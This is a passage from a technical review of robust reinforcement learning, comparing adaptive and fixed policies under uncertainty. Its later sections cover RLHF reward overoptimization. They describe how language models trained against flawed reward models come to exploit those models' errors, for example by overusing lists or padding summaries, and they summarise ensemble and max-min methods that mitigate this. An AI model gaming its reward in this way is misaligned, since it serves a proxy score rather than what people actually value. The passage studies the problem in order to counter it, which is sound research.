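In both problems, the risk-averse learner had a higher mean than the planner that couldn't learn and did better in the worst fifth of runs, although the worst-fifth difference in the betting problem is within the margin of error. In the driving task, even the learner that ignored risk did about as well in the worst fifth as the risk-averse planner that couldn't learn, because it found out which roads were slow, and its mean was 13.5 higher.

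In a weighted sum of these numbers, with weight λ on the mean and 1−λ on the CVaR, the planner without learning never scores best of the three. The learner that maximizes the mean scores higher than the risk-averse learner when λ is above about 0.19 in the betting game and 0.35 in the driving task. Rigter and colleagues didn't optimize any planner for such a sum, so a planner designed for it could do better than all three.

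In the betting game, learning made much more difference when the planners optimized for the worst 3% of runs. The learner's average return over those runs was 9.98, because it hardly bet. The planner without learning averaged 0. It had underestimated the risk of repeated losses, because its averaged model treats each bet as independent. In that model, the chance of losing the first two bets is (1/11)², or 0.8%. Under the prior it is about 5%, because a first loss makes it more likely that the game is unfavorable. In the driving task, the learner's lead was smaller for the worst 3% (23.5 against 20.7) than for the worst fifth, and its mean was slightly lower (29.6 against 30.1).

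The learner needs much more computation than the planner without learning. It plans while acting, which took 18 to 256 seconds per run, while the planner without learning needed one or two minutes in total. A more exhaustive method for the learning problem took 2.4 hours on the betting game, and Rigter and colleagues couldn't use it on the driving task because it scales poorly.

### Learning cautiously as data arrive

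Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, studied an agent whose uncertainty set, an interval of plausible values for each unknown transition probability, changes with the data. At any time, the agent can compute a cautious policy, the one with the best worst-case reward over these intervals. It explores with a separate, optimistic policy, so the experiments measure how good the cautious policy would be in the true environment if training stopped at a given point, and don't count the reward lost during exploration.

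The agent treats its existing interval as if it came from a certain number of earlier observations. When new data contradict the interval, the agent reduces that number, which gives the new data more influence. The interval can then move quickly, or even widen again.

Suilen and colleagues compared this method with three others on six problems, including a grid with traps and a simplified task of avoiding aircraft collisions. The first alternative used standard statistical confidence intervals, the second used single best estimates, and the third was a version of the learning algorithm UCRL2 modified to produce cautious policies. The new method was the first to find an optimal policy on every problem.

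Caution also helped during learning. In a betting game with a 20% chance of winning, the best policy is not to bet. The interval methods never bet, because betting looked bad in the worst case. The method with single estimates sometimes had misleading data and took almost 10,000 runs to recover. It also tended to overestimate its policy's return, while the interval methods usually underestimated theirs.

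In a further test, Suilen and colleagues changed the environment during training. The agent had to reach the end of a chain of 30 states as quickly as possible. One action moved it forward with probability 0.95 and otherwise sent it back to the start. A second action had these probabilities reversed, and a third moved it forward half the time. After 100 to 100,000 runs, they swapped the effects of the first two actions.

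For this test they limited how many past observations an interval could represent, so that old data couldn't outweigh new data indefinitely. Only their method found the optimal policy both before and after the swap. A lower limit made it adapt faster, but also slows learning in an environment that doesn't change. The agent also needed some random exploration, because it had to try an action that used to be bad.

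Every method in this study learns, but a fixed policy would fail on the chain. The agent needs about 69 steps on average to reach the end with the right action and about a billion with the third action. If a policy moves forward with probability p in some state before the swap, it does so with probability 1−p afterward, so every fixed policy takes more than half a billion steps on average in at least one of the two environments.

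### Choosing between prepared policies under attack

The most direct comparison between adaptive agents and fixed policies comes from *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024), which studies simulated robots whose observations an attacker can distort by a limited amount. The usual defense is a single policy trained against the strongest attack. Liu and colleagues instead prepare several policies and switch between them from one run to the next, much like the portfolios of Engelen and colleagues.

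They build the set as follows:

1. They begin with one trained policy.
2. They search for a new policy and an attack together, so that the new policy beats every policy already in the set by as much as possible under that attack.
3. They add the new policy and repeat the search until it finds little improvement or the set is large enough.

The aim is to find a set of non-dominated policies. A policy is dominated if some random mixture of the others does at least as well under every attack. During deployment, the agent picks a policy at random before each run and gradually favors the ones that have earned more reward.

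The guarantee for this procedure compares the agent with the best single policy against the attacks it met. Its average shortfall over T runs is at most

2H · √(K log K / T) + δ

where H is the number of steps in a run, K is the number of policies, each reward is at most 1, and δ is the most that a policy outside the set could add. With five policies and 800 runs, the first term is still 20% of the largest possible return, so the guarantee is weak for short deployments. Some problems also need very large sets. Liu and colleagues give one with only two states and two actions in which any set of fewer than 2^H policies leaves a gap of at least 1/4.

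The experimental results were much better than these bounds suggest. The table compares a set of five policies with WocaR-PPO, generally the strongest of the three fixed defenses. "Under attack" is the lowest average return across four kinds of attack.

| Robot | Fixed, no attack | Fixed, under attack | Adaptive, no attack | Adaptive, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 | 2,390 | 3,652 | 2,526 |
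| Walker2d | 4,156 | 2,722 | 6,319 | 5,803 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,032 | 4,269 | 7,095 | 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,596 | 3,164 | 5,769 | 4,312 |

The adaptive agent had a higher mixed score than the fixed policy on all four robots for every λ, when average reward is measured by the return without an attack and worst-case reward by the lowest return under attack. Under individual attacks, it earned a lower return than the fixed policy only once, on HalfCheetah (5,089 against 5,365). The differences are very large on Walker2d, but on Hopper they are small compared with the variation between runs.

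Adaptation may not explain the whole improvement. Training the set took about twice as long as training the fixed policies and may have produced better individual policies. The scores in the table also seem to have been measured after the agent had adapted, because it needed up to 800 runs to settle on its best policy and each score is an average over only 50.

Another test does count the reward lost while the agent adapts. In the Ant task, Liu and colleagues switched the strongest attack on and off, at regular intervals or at random. The adaptive agent's average reward since the start was consistently higher than that of the two fixed policies shown. The attacker could change between runs, so this is a mild form of changing nature, but the agent still had time to benefit from what it learned.

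A small set of policies was enough on these robots. Reducing the set from five policies to three lowered the return under the strongest attack from 5,803 to 5,783 on Walker2d and from 2,896 to 2,675 on Hopper.

### When simple policies did better than adaptive ones

Su and Petrik (2024), in *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, report contrary results. They maximize the average return over a list of candidate models, which corresponds to λ = 1. Their algorithm, CADP, computes a policy that depends only on the state and the time step, so the policy doesn't learn.

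CADP still uses some of the information in the state. If one model makes a state much easier to reach than the others do, an agent in that state is probably in that model. CADP calculates the probability of each model given the state under its current policy, improves the policy, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. On the smaller of two pest control problems, CADP had a return of −1,067, compared with −1,915 for an earlier algorithm that kept the initial model probabilities throughout.

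Su and Petrik compared CADP with three algorithms that use the whole history. MixTS is a form of Thompson sampling, and the other two treat the identity of the true model as a hidden part of the state. The last column gives the average return of an agent that knows the true model from the start.

| Problem | CADP | Best algorithm with memory | True model known |
|---|---|---|---|
| River swimming | 204 | 190 | 210 |
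| Pest control, large | −361 | −1,761 | −168 |
| Pest control, small | −1,067 | −2,857 | −882 |
| Inventory | 323 | 327 | 332 |
| HIV treatment (thousands) | 42 | 40 | 53 |

CADP's simple policy won on four of the five problems. The best policy with memory must be at least as good, because an agent can always ignore its memory and follow CADP's policy, but the two hidden-state algorithms failed to find it. On the two pest control problems and the inventory problem, neither algorithm had finished after 15 hours, while CADP took at most 70 minutes.

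MixTS was fast, but it has guarantees only for long runs. Thompson sampling tries out models without calculating whether there is enough time left to benefit. The runs lasted 50 steps, or 15 for HIV treatment. The discount factor was 0.9 in every problem except inventory, so rewards after step 20 carried only about 12% of the weight. Inventory, with a factor of 0.95, was the only problem where MixTS came out ahead.

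The last column shows the limit on what any learner could gain. Perfect knowledge of the model would add only 6 to CADP's 204 on river swimming and 9 to its 323 on inventory, but on HIV treatment it would raise 42 to 53. A designer can calculate the scores for CADP and for perfect knowledge before building an adaptive agent, and if they are close, a simple policy is probably good enough.

In longer runs the advantage can reverse. Su and Petrik prove that in some problems, the regret of every policy without memory grows in proportion to the length of the run. For worst-case reward too, the best policy may need memory, as in Grand-Clément's fork example, but an algorithm that searches for such a policy can still find a poor one.

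### When training on the average gave a better worst case

A similar puzzle appears when both policies are fixed. In *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method*, Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots for the worst case over a range of physical conditions, such as friction or body mass. Nature is static because the conditions stay the same throughout each run, and the policies depend only on the current state.

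Policies needed some preparation for different conditions. On HalfCheetah, an ordinary policy trained at a single level of friction had a return of about 10,200 at that level. Its return averaged about 2,800 over the whole range of friction and was negative at the worst level.

During training, Tanabe and colleagues' algorithm, M2TD3, adjusts the policy to increase the predicted return and the physical conditions to reduce it. Across 19 tasks, it generally had better worst-case performance than several earlier methods. But on some tasks where the return varied little with the conditions, domain randomization did better in the worst case, even though it trains only for the average.

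If a policy trained for average reward has a better worst case than one trained for worst-case reward, the worst-case training cannot have found the best policy for its objective. Tanabe and colleagues give the same explanation, because the worst case is harder to optimize than an average.

M2TD3 searches for the worst conditions using a neural network's estimates of the return, and it can get stuck on conditions that are bad but not the worst. The worst conditions also change as the policy improves. In one training run on HalfCheetah, they moved back and forth between very low, fairly low and very high friction. M2TD3 therefore tracks five candidates for the worst conditions at once and replaces any that are nearly identical or rarely turn out to be the worst.

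A softer version of the algorithm trains on a weighted average over the five candidates, with more weight on those that have more often been the worst. This lies between M2TD3 and domain randomization, and Tanabe and colleagues expected it to be easier to optimize. A designer who cares only about the worst case might therefore include some of the average during training to get a better result from the optimizer. The trade-off weight used in training can differ from the λ used to judge the finished policy.

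The choice of criterion can itself matter when data are scarce. In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied systems that respond linearly to control and have a quadratic cost. They prove that with a suitable choice of simulated environments, training for the average approaches the lowest possible cost at the best possible rate as data accumulate. With few data, controllers designed for the worst case did better because they could keep a system stable despite rough estimates of its behavior.

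Training for the average over a wider range of environments doesn't always help. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compares policies trained with no randomization and with four increasingly wide ranges, and tests each in 15 environments without further training. When the test environments were centered on the single training environment, training on a narrow range around it often improved results. Widening the range further sometimes reduced the gain. The cause could be poor optimization, or it could be that a single policy has to compromise between environments, as it would if low and high friction required different ways of walking.

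Adaptive agents can avoid this compromise. *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025) describes a common design in which the policy receives the hidden conditions, such as friction, as an extra input. During deployment, the agent estimates these conditions from its recent observations. It can then move differently on ice and on concrete if it recognizes the surface before it falls.

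## How is the mixture used to train language models on uncertain rewards?

Developers train many chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The state is a prompt, the action is a complete response, and a run usually lasts one response. The designer doesn't know the reward, meaning how much people would value each response, so the uncertainty set contains reward functions rather than transition probabilities.

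### Why errors in a reward model get exploited

RLHF has three steps:

1. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt.
2. Developers train a reward model, a neural network that gives each response a score. The difference between two scores predicts which response people prefer. For example, a lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred.
3. The language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty discourages the language model from moving far from its starting point.

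The reward model is reliable only for responses similar to the ones it learned from. If it overrates an unusual kind of response, the third step makes that kind more common. The score then keeps rising while actual quality falls, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimization.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured how unreliable the scores become. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models, called proxies, to imitate it. They checked whether responses written during training contained any word or word fragment that was implausible given the proxy's training data. The proxy agreed with the gold model in 75.9% of comparisons of responses without such fragments, but in only 58.1% of comparisons of responses with them, which is not much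 better than chance. The share of responses with implausible fragments grew during training.

### Taking the mean, the minimum or a penalty for disagreement

One remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine them: the mean score, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose five reward models score two responses, and the multiple is 0.5.

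| Scores from the five models | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The mean is higher for the first response because of a single high score, which may be an error. The other two rules rank the second response higher. The minimum protects against overrating a response as long as at least one model doesn't overrate it. The variance penalty can push the result below every model's score, as it does here, because surprisingly high scores also increase the penalty.

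Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. In some tests they deliberately mislabeled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between people. In the simplest method, they generated up to 12,500 responses and kept the one with the best combined score. All three rules for combining scores (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) improved the final gold score, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization, but the mean did when labels were noisy.

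With reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization, and adding a small penalty of 0.01 for moving away from the starting model eliminated it without notably reducing performance. With a single reward model, that added penalty had to be 20 times as large, and performance suffered.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human comparisons. The way they combined reward models' scores generally made little difference. The mean was usually at or near the top, and the minimum was worse than the alternatives overall. They trained 25 reward models per task and model size, with five fine-tuning runs from each of five pretraining runs. Reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than those from the same run and made better ensembles. On a summarization task, responses chosen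 by such an ensemble beat the starting model's responses 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble from one pretraining run and 85.3% for a single reward model.

The remaining failures came from errors that all the reward models shared. About 8% of the answers in the training comparisons for a helpful assistant were lists, but after RLHF with an ensemble, roughly half of the assistant's answers were. Models trained for summary quality wrote summaries twice as long, while models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter ones and left out numbers. If every reward model overrates lists, the lowest score is also too high, so using the worst case protects the designer only if at least one model in the uncertainty set scores the response accurately.

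The minimum is also sensitive to shifts in a single model's scores. Comparisons depend only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to one model's scores for every response to a prompt doesn't change its predictions or how the mean ranks those responses. But it can stop that model from ever giving the lowest score, so its scores no longer affect the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore trained their reward models to keep the two scores in each comparison centered near zero.

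Dai and colleagues later found that ensembles of four reward models still overoptimized, whether they used the minimum or the variance penalty. Their own method is pessimistic only about word fragments that are implausible under the reward model's training data. It gives these the lowest possible value and leaves the others unchanged. In their tests with three sizes of proxy, the gold score kept rising along with the proxy score. The method assumes that the reward model is accurate on familiar responses, so it can't correct a bias in the training data.

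### Mixing the most confident score with the lowest

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, take the mixed objective directly from Xu and Mannor. Their reward model has five output layers, called heads, on top of one shared language model. Each head gives a response a mean score and a standard deviation, which serves as a measure of the head's uncertainty. The mean score from the head with the smallest standard deviation is the nominal reward. The five heads form the uncertainty set, so each response gets the score

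λ · (score from the most confident head) + (1−λ) · (lowest score from any head)

With λ = 1, this is ordinary RLHF with the nominal reward, which is not an average over the heads.

Yan and colleagues trained each head on a random fifth of the data to make the heads differ. But all five learned to reproduce preference probabilities from the same earlier reward model, so they can inherit its errors. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't fully prevent reward hacking when all heads make similar mistakes.

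### Is it a minimum of averages or an average of minimums?

The worst-case term can be either the lowest of the heads' average scores or the average of the lowest scores for each prompt. Suppose one head scores a policy's responses to two prompts as 1 and 0, and another head scores them as 0 and 1. Each head's average is 0.5, so the lowest average is 0.5. The lowest score for each prompt is 0, so the average of the lowest scores is 0.

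This can change which policy is best. A second policy whose responses get 0.4 from both heads on both prompts scores 0.4 either way. The first policy is therefore better under the minimum of averages but worse under the average of minimums.

The minimum of averages is the worst-case reward as defined for a fixed list of environments, because the same head scores all the prompts. The average of minimums uses the lowest-scoring head for each response, which can be a different head each time. This makes the uncertainty set rectangular, and the set includes a reward function that matches neither head, under which both responses are worthless. The average of minimums is never higher than the minimum of averages.

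Yan and colleagues use both versions. Their formula for the worst-case term takes the minimum of averages over prompts, but they describe the training signal as the minimum reward, which they compare with reference ratings of individual responses. In a test with random rewards, they also take the lowest of the heads' scores. Their experiments therefore appear to use the average of minimums, as Coste and colleagues do explicitly. The average of minimums is convenient for training because the algorithm needs a score for each response as soon as the language model has written it. Finding the head with the lowest average would require scoring a large batch of prompts first, and which head is lowest could change as the policy improves.

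The per-response version is more cautious, but not necessarily further from Xu and Mannor's original method, which also takes the worst-case reward separately in each state.

### What happened as λ varied

Yan and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with λ = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. They tested each version on 16 benchmarks after 200 and 800 training steps. Compared with standard training (λ = 1), they report that average accuracy rose by

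- 0.99% for λ = 0.4 and 1.40% for λ = 0.6 after 200 steps
- 2.42% for λ = 0.4 and 2.03% for λ = 0.6 after 800 steps

These figures match the average relative gains on the 15 benchmarks that measure accuracy. In percentage points, the gains are between about 0.6 and 1.1. Applying the same calculation to the published scores gives results for the whole sweep, though the figures at 800 steps differ slightly from the reported ones.

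| Relative gain over λ = 1 | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 200 steps | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| After 800 steps | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.5% | 2.1% | 1.3% |

After 200 steps, the mixtures were better than either extreme, but after 800 steps, the pure minimum did almost as well as the best mixture. The results support giving the lowest score some weight, but are weak evidence about the best value of λ.

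GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, accounts for between two fifths and half of the reported gains at 800 steps. Standard training lowered accuracy on it from 33.2% to 31.5%, while training with λ = 0.4 raised it to 36.2%. The published scores have no margins of error. On a test of emotional understanding, the same starting model scores 61.7 in the first set of results and 64.9 in the second, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

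Benchmark accuracy also measures neither the nominal reward nor the lowest score from the five heads, which are the two terms of the mixed objective. The experiment therefore shows how λ affected general ability, but not the trade-off between average and worst-case reward. Xu and Mannor did trace that trade-off for their maintenance problem.

Yan and colleagues also trained on the mean of the five heads. The results fell between those from training on the lowest score and those from training on the highest, and performance tended to decline after 800 steps. The mixture with λ = 0.6 did better than the mean on most of the benchmarks where training had a significant effect. Eisenstein and colleagues, in contrast, found that the mean was usually as good as any alternative, but the two studies used different reward models and tests.

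To explain why caution helps, Yan and colleagues compared training on the lowest score with training on the highest. The lowest score worked better on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, the highest worked better on three, and they tied on one. One suggested reason is that a prompt usually has many good answers. If a low score makes the language model miss one, it can still find another, but a high score for a bad answer teaches it to give that answer.

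A second, less convincing explanation is that taking the minimum reduces noise. When a reward model has no information about how good a response is, its score may be close to random. Yan and colleagues argue that the minimum varies less than a single score, so it causes smaller random changes in the language model. They tested this by drawing each head's score at random from a normal distribution. Performance fell less with the minimum of these scores than with ordinary random scores, and it fell least when every reward was zero. But for five independent normal scores with a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of the minimum is about 0.67, while that of the mean is only 0.45. If reducing noise were the main benefit, the mean should work better than the minimum.

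### The worst case over all correlated rewards

An ensemble covers only the reward functions that its members learn. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) instead consider every reward function that has a given correlation r with the proxy. They measure the correlation on the behavior of a reference policy, such as the language model before RLHF. They then train a policy to maximize its lowest expected reward over this set of reward functions. This objective is a minimum of averages with λ = 0.

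The worst case has a simple formula. We can split any reward function in the set into r times the proxy plus √(1−r²) times a part that is uncorrelated with the proxy. All of them are scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. Nature controls only the uncorrelated part, and the worst it can do gives

worst(π) = r · P − √(1−r²) · √(D − P²)

Here P is the policy's expected proxy reward. D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the policy's behavior has moved from the reference policy's. D is 0 if the two policies behave identically.

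Suppose a policy has P = 1 and D = 2. Its worst-case reward is about 0.46 if r = 0.9 and about −0.52 if r = 0.4. The reference policy scores 0 for every r, so the new policy beats it in the worst case only if r is above about 0.71. Like a lower λ, a lower correlation r makes the designer more cautious, but it does so by enlarging the uncertainty set.

The formula doesn't apply if the policy takes actions that the reference policy never takes. The correlation doesn't constrain the rewards for those actions, so the worst case has no lower limit. Liu, Sun and Zheng leave such runs out when they compute worst-case rewards.

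They tested the method on four simulated control problems and one language-model problem. In the language-model problem, a 70-million-parameter model provided the proxy reward and an eight-billion-parameter model provided the true reward. They mainly compared the method with ORPO, an earlier method that maximizes the proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The table gives the language-model results with r = 0.4. The ensemble's proxy and true rewards are converted from the raw scores.

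| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ensemble | about 1.3 | about 2.3 | below −0.10 |
| ORPO | 0.63 | 8.30 | −1.84 |
| Max-min | 0.84 | 5.38 | −0.10 |

The ensemble had the highest proxy reward but the lowest true reward of the three trained policies. Max-min training had a much better worst case than ORPO, but its true reward was about a third lower. If we use the true reward in place of the average, max-min training has a higher mixed score than ORPO when λ is below about 0.37.

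The reference policy has a better worst case than any of the trained policies. It also beats the max-min policies on this measure in the other four problems. Max-min training therefore did not find the policy with the best worst case, even though that is what it is meant to maximize. It did find policies with a higher true reward than the reference policy, which a designer with a positive λ would also value.

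Liu, Sun and Zheng also measured average reward over the uncertainty set in two of the control problems, traffic and pandemic response, but not for the language model. They drew 1,000 reward functions at each of several correlation levels and scored every policy under all of them. Max-min training had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations.

### Other recent work

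Other recent methods also consider only the worst case. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) does this for direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons between responses without a separate reward model. The change in a response's probability during training serves as its implied reward. The method trains several language models, takes the lowest implied reward for each response across the models, and derives the final policy from these minimums.

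*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues that a reward model should output a probability distribution for each response instead of a single score. The designer could then compute a mean, a low quantile or a mixture from the same model. As with the five heads, the reliability of any such rule would depend on whether the distribution reflects the reward model's real errors.

### Can the trained policies adapt?

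None of these methods trains a policy to learn after deployment which reward function is correct. Coste and colleagues collect all human feedback in advance and never update their reward models while training the policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng fix the proxy, the reference policy and the correlation in advance, and note that this limits the method's ability to use new information.

A language model's responses depend on the conversation so far, so it is formally a history-dependent policy. For example, it may give shorter answers after a user complains about long ones. But these studies score one response at a time, so training doesn't reward the model for asking a question now so it can give better answers later. The model also doesn't see a reward after each response, unlike the agent at the slot machine.

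Developers can collect new comparisons between rounds of training and learn from them. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies four such rounds. Different ways of combining the reward models performed similarly. With small reward models, none worked as well as pooling the comparisons from all rounds to train a new reward model. With larger reward models, the ensemble and the minimum came close to pooling by the fourth round.

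The choice between the two kinds of minimum would matter for a language model that could adapt. In the two-head example, the model could learn which head was right from a user's reaction to the first response, and use that to answer the second prompt. This could raise the guaranteed reward under the minimum of averages, where nature is static, but not under the average of minimums, where nature is changing.
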